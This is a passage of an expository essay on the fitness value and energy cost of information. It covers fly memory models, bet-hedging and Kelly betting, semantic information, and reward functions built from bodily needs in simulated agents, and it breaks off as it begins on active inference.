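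Subtracting a penalty for energy use would make the predicting fly more economical. But if the penalty were fixed, the lesson in the earlier example would carry the same penalty for a full fly as for a half-full one, even though it adds seven times as much hazard for the half-full fly.

### How much depends on the assumed curve

What a half-full fly should do depends heavily on the assumed starvation curve. In their simulation, Girard and colleagues used a hazard of exp(−20E) per hour, where E is the reserve in joules. Jiang and colleagues take a full reserve to be about one joule, so a half-full fly has about half a joule. At that reserve, the daily hazard is about 0.001 on Girard and colleagues' curve and 0.142 on Jiang and colleagues' curve.

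On that curve, the lesson that uses 0.135 of a reserve raises the daily hazard of the fly with a half-full reserve to only about 0.016. Anaesthesia-resistant memory would leave it with an average stimulus hazard of 0.06, so the fly should now choose long-term memory, the opposite of the original result. Under the table's simplified assumptions, long-term memory becomes the better choice at a reserve of about 0.43, down from about 0.65.

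Both curves get steeper as the reserve falls, so a lesson adds more hazard for a hungrier fly. This supports the general idea of switching, but the reserve level at which a real fly should switch remains unknown. Jiang and colleagues think the curve would be straightforward to measure.

The model may also underestimate the energy needed to keep a memory, because its flies spend energy only once, when the memory forms. In Karbowski's model of a synapse, the energy a memory uses grows in proportion to how long it lasts. If fly memories work this way, a memory that lasts for weeks could use far more energy than the fly model includes, and long-term memory would be worth the energy less often.

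### Food and offspring

The model does worse on learning about food. In this version, approaching an odour adds half of a full energy reserve, the fly uses a fixed amount each day, and starvation is the only hazard. When food came daily, short-lived memory worked best because each meal refreshed it. When food came every two days, long-term memory worked better, and it extended life most for flies with high initial reserves.

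Real flies do the reverse, forming long-term memories of food odours only when hungry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might need another scarce resource or have another drawback. Either could explain why a well-fed fly doesn't form the memory, but the model would still need a reason for a hungry fly to form it. Hunger may make food more valuable to the fly. The thesis describes a circuit through which hunger signals determine whether a fly acts on a food memory, and the model's decision network has no equivalent.

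The food results also depend on the size of the meal. In Jiang and colleagues' preprint, a meal added only 0.05 of a reserve, and long-term memory was never better than short-lived memory. The published version used a meal ten times larger.

A more basic limitation is that mean lifetime isn't fitness. A fly that lives for 50 days without reproducing leaves no descendants. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a population might benefit from a wide spread of lifetimes, so that some flies survive a famine. Suppose one strategy lets every fly last ten days without food, while a second lets half the flies last two days and the other half 18. The mean is the same, but only the second strategy leaves survivors after a 12-day famine. For this reason, biologists often measure fitness in changing environments by a population's long-run growth rate.

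## Long-run growth and the value of information

A population grows by multiplication. If g_t is the growth factor in generation t (the average number of surviving offspring per individual), a population that starts with N₀ members has

N₀ × g₁ × g₂ × … × g_T

members after T generations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the long-run growth rate is the average of log g. With logarithms to base 2, a rate of 1 bit per generation means that the population doubles every generation.

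A population can die out even when the ordinary average of g is above 1. Suppose a population quadruples in good years and shrinks to a fifth of its size in bad years, and the two are equally common. Its average growth factor is 2.1, but a good year and a bad year together multiply it by 0.8, so it is dying out. A single year with a factor of zero ends any population, however large, and makes the average logarithm of g minus infinity. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *The fitness value of information*, therefore measure fitness by the average logarithm. Over enough generations, the lineage with the highest average logarithm almost certainly outgrows the others.

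### Hedging against a bad year

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's simplest model, an annual organism develops into one of two types before the year's conditions are clear, and leaves offspring only if its type matches the year. Suppose 75% of years are wet and 25% are dry, in random order, and each organism of the matching type leaves four offspring.

A lineage of only wet-type plants averages three offspring per plant, more than any mixture does. But it dies out in the first dry year, so its chance of lasting ten years is about 6%. A lineage split evenly between the types loses half its plants each year, but the survivors leave four offspring each, so the lineage doubles every year.

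A single genotype can produce such a mixture if each seed develops into one type or the other at random. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Some seeds of annual plants stay dormant even when conditions are good, and a few bacteria in a colony stop dividing even when no antibiotic is present, which protects them if one arrives. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* (Law and Xue, 2023) cites evidence that fewer seeds germinate where local conditions vary more, as expected if dormancy is a form of bet-hedging. But it is hard to prove that any particular mixture is bet-hedging, because genetic differences between individuals can produce the same variety (*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*).

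The mathematics comes from a gambling problem in Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). A gambler receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. If the tips are right 75% of the time, staking everything on every tip gives the highest expected capital, about 58 times the original after ten bets. However, the gambler then has a 6% chance of having 1,024 times the original and a 94% chance of having nothing.

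If the gambler instead stakes a fraction ℓ of his capital each time, and the tips are right with probability r, his long-run growth rate is

G = r log(1 + ℓ) + (1 − r) log(1 − ℓ).

Long-run growth is highest when ℓ = 2r − 1. If r is 0.75, the gambler should stake half his capital on each bet, and his capital will then typically grow by 14% per bet. Kelly showed that, with probability one, this gambler will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

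The logarithm in Kelly's argument comes from reinvestment, not from a dislike of risk. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but can't reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. A fly's energy reserve is more like this case, since a meal adds to the reserve rather than multiplying it. The logarithm applies instead to the growth of the fly's lineage.

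The argument for hedging is much stronger for risks that hit everyone at once, such as drought or famine, than for risks that affect individuals separately, such as predation. Bergstrom and Lachmann call the first kind aggregate risk and the second idiosyncratic risk. If each plant in the example had its own independent weather, about 75% of the wet-type plants in a large population would match their conditions every year. A lineage of only wet-type plants would then triple each year with almost no danger of extinction, and hedging would only slow its growth.

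### Growth as a prediction score

The best mixture under aggregate risk follows from a short derivation. Let p_i be the frequency of environment i, f_i the number of offspring that a matching individual leaves, and q_i the share of the lineage that develops into type i. In environment i only that share reproduces, so the growth factor is f_i q_i. The average logarithm is

G = Σ p_i log(f_i q_i) = E[log f] − H(p) − KL(p‖q).

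The term E[log f] would be the growth rate if every individual matched its environment every time. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i measures how uncertain the environment is, and no choice of mixture can reduce it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the growth lost when the mixture q differs from the frequencies p. It is zero only when q = p.

The sum of H(p) and KL(p‖q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i. So in this model, maximising growth over q is the same as minimising cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in pretraining. The shares of the types correspond to a language model's predicted probabilities. The payoffs f_i affect how fast the lineage grows, but not which mixture is best. Kelly found the same in betting. If the racetrack takes no cut, the gambler should ignore the posted odds and divide his money in proportion to each horse's probability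 of winning.

In the example, log 4 is 2 bits and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. A lineage with 75% wet-type plants therefore grows by about 1.19 bits per generation, and one with an even split grows by 1.0. If both start at the same size, the first is about 480,000 times larger after 100 typical years. If either share is zero, the cross-entropy is infinite and the lineage eventually dies out.

This can happen without any plant predicting anything. Suppose many lineages with different mixtures compete. A wet year multiplies each lineage's share of the population by a factor proportional to its fraction of wet-type plants. The payoff of four cancels out because it is the same for every lineage. This is Bayes' rule with lineages in place of hypotheses. Each seed develops according to odds it inherited, and selection among lineages fits those odds to the weather.

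### When mistakes aren't fatal

The equivalence between growth and prediction depends on mismatched plants leaving no offspring. Suppose each of them leaves one. If x is the share of wet-type plants, the growth factor is now 1 + 3x in a wet year and 4 − 3x in a dry one, so

G = p log(1 + 3x) + (1 − p) log(4 − 3x),

where p is the frequency of wet years. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (5p − 1)/3, which is about 0.92 when p is 0.75.

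| Share of wet-type plants | Growth if mismatched plants leave none (bits) | Growth if they leave one each (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1.00 | extinction | 1.50 |

Matching the proportion of wet-type plants to the frequency of wet years is now slightly worse than producing only wet-type plants, the strategy that led to extinction before. Wet-type plants that survive a dry year already provide most of that year's growth, so the lineage should produce few dry-type plants, and none if more than 80% of years are wet.

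The best mixture is a worse forecast than the one that copies the frequencies, with a cross-entropy of 0.99 bits compared with 0.81. The lineage still needs an accurate estimate of p, because p appears in the formula for x, but it also needs to account for how harmful each mistake would be, which cross-entropy doesn't measure. A learner with the lowest possible loss can therefore still act badly if it divides its resources according to its predictions alone.

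Seeds provide a more realistic example, because their two possible mistakes have very different consequences. In a classic model by Dan Cohen, which Law and Xue review, a seed that germinates in a good year produces Y new seeds, while one that germinates in a bad year produces none. A dormant seed survives until the next year with probability V, whatever the weather. The best share to germinate is

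(pY − V)/(Y − V),

where p is now the frequency of good years. With Law and Xue's values of Y = 4 and V = 0.9, and equal numbers of good and bad years, only about 35% of seeds should germinate. The population then grows by about 8% a year, compared with 5% if half the seeds germinate. Germinating in a bad year is fatal, whereas staying dormant in a good year only wastes an opportunity. As Y gets very large, the wasted opportunity matters more and the best share approaches p.

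In some models, cross-entropy remains the right score but the target distribution changes. In *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025) modelled self-copying molecules in a flow reactor, a vessel where ingredients flow in and the mixture flows out. Each environment favours a different molecule, which eventually takes over. The goal is to maximise productivity, the average rate at which the molecules flow out.

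If the favoured molecule starts rare, it needs time to catch up. Because it grows exponentially, the delay depends on the logarithm of its starting share, so the lost productivity is proportional to a cross-entropy. But slower molecules take longer to catch up, so if the flow rate is always the same, the best starting mixture weights each environment by its frequency divided by the growth rate of the molecule that wins there.

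Piñero and colleagues apply this to real molecules that copy themselves under light. The molecule that wins in weak light has a growth constant of 2.88, and the one that wins in strong light has a growth constant of 11.2. If the two kinds of light are equally common, the slower molecule makes up about 80% of the starting mixture under the formula. This figure assumes an ideal mixture, which the actual chemistry can't always produce. The experiment that Piñero and colleagues propose would have to test it.

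### What a cue is worth

Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of a cue as the difference between the best growth rate with it and the best without it. In the original example, a perfect forecast would let every plant match the year's conditions, raising the growth rate from 1.19 bits to 2. The gain of 0.81 bits equals the entropy of the environment.

For an imperfect cue, the gain in this model is the mutual information between cue and environment, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment on average. A forecast that is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry years has about 0.21 bits of mutual information with the weather. The lineage should produce 92% wet-type plants after a forecast of rain and 43% after a forecast of drought, which gives a growth rate of 1.40 bits per generation.

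Information and growth correspond because both can be measured in doublings. Bergstrom and Lachmann give the example of ten equally likely environments, each fatal to all but one type. Without a cue, a tenth of the population survives. A one-bit cue halves the number of possible environments to five, so the surviving share doubles to a fifth.

They also prove that a cue's fitness value can't exceed its mutual information, whatever the payoffs. For a perfect cue, the proof compares an informed lineage, which follows the best mixture for each cue, with an uninformed one. The uninformed lineage splits into groups, one for each cue, that always follow the best mixture for that cue. Each group's share of the lineage equals the probability of its cue, P(c). When cue c occurs, a share P(c) of the uninformed lineage is therefore doing what the informed lineage does. The uninformed lineage grows by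 at least P(c) times as much, so its log growth is lower by at most log(1/P(c)). The average of this bound over all cues is the cue's entropy, which equals the mutual information when the cue is perfect. The result extends to imperfect cues.

A cue's value equals its mutual information only if the lineage should keep producing every type, both without the cue and after every possible cue. Otherwise the value is usually lower. In the version where mismatched plants leave one offspring, hedging raises long-run growth only when the probability of a wet year is between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecast that is right 55% of the time keeps the probability in that range, so its value equals its mutual information, about 0.005 bits. The forecast that is right 80% of the time sometimes raises the probability to 0.92, where the lineage stops hedging, so its value is 0.16 bits, lower than its mutual information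 of 0.21 bits.

A cue can also carry information without increasing growth. If 90% of years are wet and a forecast is right 60% of the time, the probability of a wet year is still about 0.86 after a dry forecast. The plants should all be wet-type whatever the forecast is, so the forecast's 0.01 bits of information don't increase growth.

The upper limit depends on every individual receiving the same cue. An investor can collect information in one place and make a single decision, but *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) notes that organisms may each process information separately, and that its value can then exceed the mutual information. Suppose each plant in the original example makes its own forecast, with an independent 80% chance of being right. The plants' mistakes then no longer all happen in the same year, so the mistakes also work as a hedge.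 Each year 80% of the plants match their environment, and the lineage grows by log 3.2, or about 1.68 bits. This is 0.49 bits more than the best mixture without a forecast, a gain more than twice the mutual information between one plant's forecast and the weather.

### Paying for the cue

These values leave out the energy needed to get the cue, so the fitness value is the most growth a lineage should give up for it. If getting the cue reduces every plant's offspring by a fraction c, it lowers growth by log(1/(1 − c)). With a shared forecast worth 0.21 bits, the lineage breaks even when c is about 14%. In the milder version, where the same forecast is worth 0.16 bits, it breaks even at 10%.

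To express this limit in joules, we would need to know how many offspring the energy would otherwise have produced. That number varies between organisms and with their energy reserves, so there is no fixed conversion between bits and joules. In the fly model, for example, learning the same thing can be far more dangerous for a hungry animal than for a well-fed one.

Nemenman (2011), in *Information theory and adaptation*, lists two more factors that reduce the value of information: the delay in getting it and the organism's limited ability to use it. Because every action takes time, information about the present is useful only as far as it helps to predict the future. Nemenman added that no experiment had yet shown whether real bacteria achieve the maximum growth advantage the theory allows.

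Organisms can get some information about their environment without a sensor. Law and Xue simulated seeds whose chance of germinating depended on their age, in an environment where bad spells lasted about five years. A seed that has been dormant for several years is more likely to be near the end of a bad spell, so its age helps to predict the weather. Populations that used this cue grew faster than those with a fixed germination share. Growth rose with the number of ages the seeds could distinguish, but levelled off above about five. When each year's weather was independent of the last, the best germination share was the same at every age. Seeds age whether or not they use the cue, but a real seed would still need some mechanism that makes germination depend on age.

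A small amount of information can provide most of the benefit. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) modelled populations that switch between two types in a changing environment. They measured fitness on a scale from 0, where the types are independent of the environment, to 1, where every individual always matches it. In their symmetric model, with two equally common environments, fitness is 0.6 when 80% of individuals match on average, which takes 0.28 bits of mutual information. Going from 0.6 to 1 takes another 0.72 bits. The model leaves out the resources needed to acquire information, but if each additional bit takes at least as many as the last, a population should usually stop well short of perfect information.

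They also found that more information is guaranteed to raise fitness on their scale only if the overall frequencies of the environments and the types stay fixed. In a model of bacteria that can be dormant or growing, they made an antibiotic progressively more lethal. The mutual information between the bacteria and their environment kept rising, because the antibiotic killed more of the mismatched cells. Fitness on their scale rose and then fell, while the population's actual growth rate fell throughout.

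### Information that keeps a system going

Growth rate measures the value of information to a lineage. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a measure that also applies to systems that don't reproduce or aren't alive. It defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that helps the system keep existing.

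To find the value of the information, they compare two versions of the same world. In the first, each system starts with its actual correlations with its environment. The second keeps the same systems and environments but scrambles the correlations, for example by pairing systems with environments at random. Both versions then run for the same length of time. The value of the information is the difference between their viabilities at the end, where viability measures how well a system is maintaining its existence.

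Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many are still intact a year later, so a rock's information about its field has very little value. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but moving it to another stretch of equally warm ocean hardly affects it over the next hour. A bird that remembers where it has hidden food in a forest is more likely to die within the year if it is moved to another forest, where its memories are useless. The hurricane and the bird both need energy to persist, but only the bird depends on information about where to find it.

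The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

Scrambling all the information shows its total value, but not which parts matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, which removes the system's ability to distinguish between some states of the environment. They look for the version that preserves the fewest bits without lowering viability, and count those bits as semantic. If an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival, only the bit about food is semantic.

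A learner that minimises cross-entropy makes no such distinction. If all 1,001 bits are independent and equally uncertain, learning any one of them lowers the loss by the same amount, so the location of the food accounts for about a thousandth of the possible improvement. An animal that uses energy to store each bit would waste energy by learning the other 1,000.

However, scrambling doesn't measure that waste, because it makes the bird's memories wrong without giving back the energy the bird used to form them. The comparison therefore captures only the benefit of the information. To compare this benefit with the energy used, Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the gain in viability by the number of bits. They justify this with physical results on the minimum energy needed to acquire information. Real memories can use vastly more than the minimum, as the fly estimates suggest, so the number of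 bits may be a poor guide to how much energy they use.

### Is low entropy the same as staying alive?

The results also depend on how one measures viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, so a system counts as more viable when the probability distribution over its possible states is less spread out. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. If the distribution is spread widely, very little probability can fall on the living arrangements, so low entropy is necessary for staying alive. Entropy is also convenient for physicists because its connections with heat and work are well understood.

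But a system can have low entropy without being alive. A flock of birds frozen solid in identical positions would have lower entropy than a living flock, whose members are doing different things. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a low-entropy distribution can assign low probability to the viable states. They also point out that entropy doesn't determine a system's identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. Measuring the distance from thermodynamic equilibrium instead would fit the idea that living things resist decay, but many systems with a constant flow of energy have no equilibrium distribution to measure from.

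Expected lifetime, the objective in the fly model, is easier to interpret. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of foraging agents that use this objective. Adding a little noise to an agent's food sensors did not affect its lifetime, but beyond a threshold, more noise shortened it. The information lost below the threshold therefore made no difference to survival. However, information about where to find a mate can look worthless or harmful when measured by lifetime, even if it is valuable to the lineage.

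Researchers also disagree about whether viability is the system's own goal. Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, write that it emerges from the system's dynamics and isn't imposed from outside. In the more cautious 2018 paper, the scientist chooses the viability function, though it might be possible in principle to derive one objectively. The 2018 position seems easier to defend, because the dynamics determine how long a forager lives but not whether lifetime, entropy or something else is the right measure of how well it is doing.

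Perhaps the most natural measure of viability is the probability that the system is in a viable state, but using it requires a list of those states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider this list extremely hard to write for *E. coli*. For an animal, physiologists can at least name some of the variables that must stay within limits, such as body temperature and blood sugar.

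## Reward built from bodily needs

An animal can sense its temperature and blood sugar, at least indirectly, but it can't sense its fitness. The number of descendants it leaves depends partly on what happens after it dies, and an early death, the clearest evidence of failure, comes too late to learn from. An animal that learns from reward therefore needs a reward based on things it can detect during its life, and it has to inherit at least the beginnings of that reward.

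### Inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated a population whose agents inherit their goals. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's current situation is and stays the same throughout its life. The action network chooses moves and changes with experience, so that the agent repeats moves that raise the score and avoids those that lower it. Moving drains the agent's energy, eating plants restores it, and carnivores damage its health. An agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero. Agents with enough energy reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered networks. Selection can therefore shape what the agents learn to pursue, without anyone specifying it.

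The original report gave few of the simulation's settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran each version 4,000 times. Each run ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

| Version | Mean length of run (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
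| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning seems to account for most of the improvement. Populations that learned without inheriting anything lasted almost as long as those that also inherited goals, a difference of only about 6%. The limit of 2,000 steps may have given selection too little time, and it cut short 12% of the runs with both learning and evolution. Still, these results are weak evidence that inherited goals matter much.

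### A reward for drinking

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested more directly whether a learner can benefit from a reward that differs from its fitness. They defined a learner's optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments it might live in. The learner receives only the rewards, not its fitness score, and learns to collect as much reward as it can.

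In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The food and water locations vary between lives, so each agent has to learn them.

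Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, even though water adds no fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. But agents with a very large thirst penalty stayed hydrated and ate too little.

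With unlimited experience, an agent rewarded only for eating should also learn to drink, because its learning method eventually converges on the best behaviour. The thirst penalty helps because the agent has only a limited lifetime in which to learn. Drinking makes eating possible in every environment, so the reward function can penalise thirst from the start and leave the agent to learn where the water is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer may get better results from an artificial agent with limited abilities by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

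The thirst penalty came from an exhaustive search, which natural selection can't carry out. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a more natural setting, in which agents inherit mutated versions of their parents' reward functions, learn from those rewards, and die of hunger or old age. No central procedure ranks the agents or chooses which ones reproduce.

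### When the proxy stops working

A reward that selection favoured in one environment can be useless in another. Singh and colleagues also studied agents that had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a slightly higher reward for a half-open box than for a closed one, so agents spent half their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might call play, and were ready when the food arrived. If the food had never arrived, the same reward would have kept them opening empty boxes for their whole lives.

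Artificial sweeteners cause a similar problem for real animals. A sweet taste usually indicates calories, but saccharin has none, and animals still seek it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) suggests that animals estimate from taste and smell how much a food will reduce their need, and that saccharin makes them overestimate it. Fruit flies are partly protected because sweetness without calories leaves them with only a short-term memory.

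Birth control is a more contested example. People can now have sex without having children, so the desire for sex seems to have failed as a proxy for reproduction. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes this. It argues that people may have inherited a preference for small families in forager-like societies and large ones in farming societies. If wealth makes modern life more forager-like, people want fewer children for the same reasons their ancestors did. But a preference that works as it did before can still fail as a proxy for reproduction. Whether this one has failed depends on whether smaller families now lead to more descendants in the long run, which the argument doesn't settle.

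### Set points and drive

Keramati and Gutkin's theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, defines reward by its effect on the body. Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions within narrow limits. The theory represents the body's state as a list of variables, such as glucose level and temperature, each with a set point. A set point may be a target stored in the brain or just the level at which opposing processes balance, and the theory can treat both the same way.

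The drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h_i\* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here H is the body's current state, h_i is the level of variable i, h_i\* is its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how strongly large deviations count.

When m = n = 1, this formula gives city-block distance (the sum of the separate deviations), not Euclidean (straight-line) distance as the published paper says. An animal that is three units short of food and four short of water then has a drive of 7. Euclidean distance, which would be 5, requires m = n = 2. The paper's appendix also uses squared deviations for a case it labels m/n = 1, though these require n = 2 and m = 1. Neither error affects the main proof, which works for any of these versions of the drive.

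The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If K is the change that the outcome makes to the body, then

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

If drive is the squared deviation from a set point, 30 units of food give an animal with a deficit of 40 units a reward of 40² − 10² = 1,500. An animal with a deficit of 10 would overshoot its set point by 20, so the same food gives it a reward of 10² − 20² = −300. At a deficit of 15, the reward is zero because the animal ends up as far above the set point as it started below.

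With squared deviations, each need counts separately, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. But in real animals, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin's model can reproduce such effects if n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 3, for example, one unit of food is worth about 1.5 to an animal that is two units short of food and has enough water. If the animal is also three units short of water, the food is worth only about 0.25.

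The theory also predicts that animals avoid risk. If reward is the reduction in squared deviation, an animal with a deficit of 40 gets a reward of 1,500 from a guaranteed 30 units of food, but an average of only 600 from an even chance of 60 units or nothing. Avoiding risk is usually sensible because large deviations are dangerous. But an animal that needs 50 units to survive the night should take the gamble, and this reward would lead it to choose the guaranteed 30 units.

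### More reward, steadier body

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts the future. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, multiplied by a further γ, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

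D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so if γ is less than 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the bracketed term, the discounted sum of later drives. Seeking reward is then the same objective as staying near the set points.

If γ equals 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the sum disappears. The total reward is then the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. The table compares three agents that start with a deficit of 10 units (and so a drive of 100) and eventually eat enough to reach the set point.

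| What the agent does | Drive at each step | Reward if γ = 0.9 | Reward if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 100, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Waits two steps, then eats | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 81 | 100 |
| Lets its deficit reach 40, then eats | 100, 1,600, 0 | −60 | 100 |

Without discounting, an agent that nearly starves gets the same total reward as one that eats immediately, because the large reward for its late meal cancels the earlier punishment.

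Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount rewards to stay stable, and offer this as a reason why they do. Their argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that minimised its total drive over its lifetime would stay near its set points without discounting. The risk of death, which makes Jiang and colleagues' simulated flies discount, seems a more basic explanation because it doesn't depend on how reward is defined.

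The proof also leaves out death, as it considers only paths that end at the set point. If an agent dies with a drive of 1,600 and gets no further rewards, its total reward is the same as if it had stayed at 1,600 forever. Under this reward, dying is therefore no worse than surviving indefinitely on the edge of starvation, whereas in the fly model an animal that dies loses everything it could still have gained.

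The theory suggests how an inexperienced animal might avoid fatal states without trying them. In one simulation, agents could raise or lower their internal state by one unit at a time. They started 30 units from the set point and were punished for each step further away. The largest deviation among 100,000 agents over 1,500 trials was 61 units. The agents avoided fatal states only if a deviation of 61 units isn't fatal. They could also always turn back, whereas an animal without food keeps losing energy whatever it does.

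### What the theory explains in real animals

Animals often respond before their temperature changes, unlike a simple thermostat, which responds afterward. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and had almost disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. In the model, warming up after the cue earns more reward than doing nothing because it makes the later deviation smaller.

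Another experiment separated the sensation of drinking from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and connected a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key. Further tests showed that satiation depended on the total amount of water received, by either route. This suggests that the reward comes from a sensory estimate of the change in the body, while the actual change determines when the animal stops.

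To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very palatable food. With squared deviations, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. If T is 600, the 30-unit meal that was worth −300 at a deficit of 10 is now worth 300, as if the deficit were 20. In simulation, agents with access to such food settled above their original set point. But T was added to produce overeating, so the simulation describes the problem without explaining why some foods have this effect.

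Evidence from neuroscience also links bodily needs to reward. Dopamine neurons, whose activity seems to represent reward prediction errors, fire as soon as an animal gets unexpected food, long before digestion could reduce its need. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, increases their activity, and leptin and insulin reduce it. Orexin neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates bodily needs, respond to food deprivation and also excite dopamine neurons.

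These findings show that the body's state affects the reward signal, but they don't show that the signal equals a reduction in drive. They would also fit several older models, in which reward is the size of the meal multiplied by the level of hunger. The predictions differ when a meal is too large. In the older models a bigger meal is always better, whereas under drive reduction a meal's value rises with its size and then falls. If drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint and the deficit is 10, then 10 units of food are worth 100, 20 are worth nothing and 30 are worth −300. Keramati and Gutkin present this rise and fall as a prediction for others to test.

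### A simulated animal with two nutrients

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to an agent that also has to learn to walk. The agent is a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints, and it uses up two nutrients, red and blue, at a constant rate. It is surrounded by ten red and ten blue food balls, each of which supplies enough of its nutrient for about 33 seconds. The agent dies if either nutrient level goes too far above or below its set point. The reward is the reduction in the levels' squared deviation from their set points, minus small penalties for effort and poor posture.

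After training, Yoshida and colleagues stopped the agent's learning and gave it food with a fixed mixture of both nutrients, from 20% to 80% red. An animal in this position can't reach both targets. Biologists have identified several ways real animals compromise, three of which occur in locusts. The table applies each to a food with twice as much red as blue, when the animal needs 12 units of each nutrient.

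| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the combined target | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Make the excess of one equal the shortage of the other | 16 | 8 |
| Meet the target for blue and ignore red | 24 | 12 |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function but different metabolisms. They followed the first rule when the body used each nutrient separately, the second when a surplus of one nutrient could replace a shortage of the other, and the third when the level of red never changed. Yoshida and colleagues also kept the first metabolism and gave blue more weight in the drive. As blue's weight rose from equal to red's to 16 times as large, behaviour moved gradually from the first rule towards the third.

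To some extent, the patterns follow from the set-up. An agent whose red level never changes has no reason to regulate red, and one whose surplus of red replaces missing blue has reason to regulate mainly the total. It is more impressive that the agent learned to walk, find food and choose between foods from a reward based almost entirely on its internal state. The comparison with locusts applies only to the shape of the curves, because the two nutrients don't correspond to real ones. The statistics also leave out agents that died during the tests.

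The agents also showed how a learned proxy can fail. In training, blue balls contained blue nutrient, so agents short of that nutrient learned to go to blue balls. In the tests, every ball had the same contents whatever its colour. When those contents were mostly red nutrient, agents short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls and ended up with far too much red nutrient. Their reward still matched their needs, but it couldn't correct their behaviour because they had stopped learning.

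These agents have a reserve, but learning does not deplete it. Training ran for up to 150 million simulated steps, equivalent to about 87 days, and no change to the network's weights reduced either nutrient. The agents therefore never had to choose, as the fly does, between storing what they learned and saving energy.

### Acting to make observations expected

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from his free-energy theory of the brain, describes the same kind of stability without using reward. An agent has a model of what it should observe and acts so that its observations match the model. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is its probability under the model.

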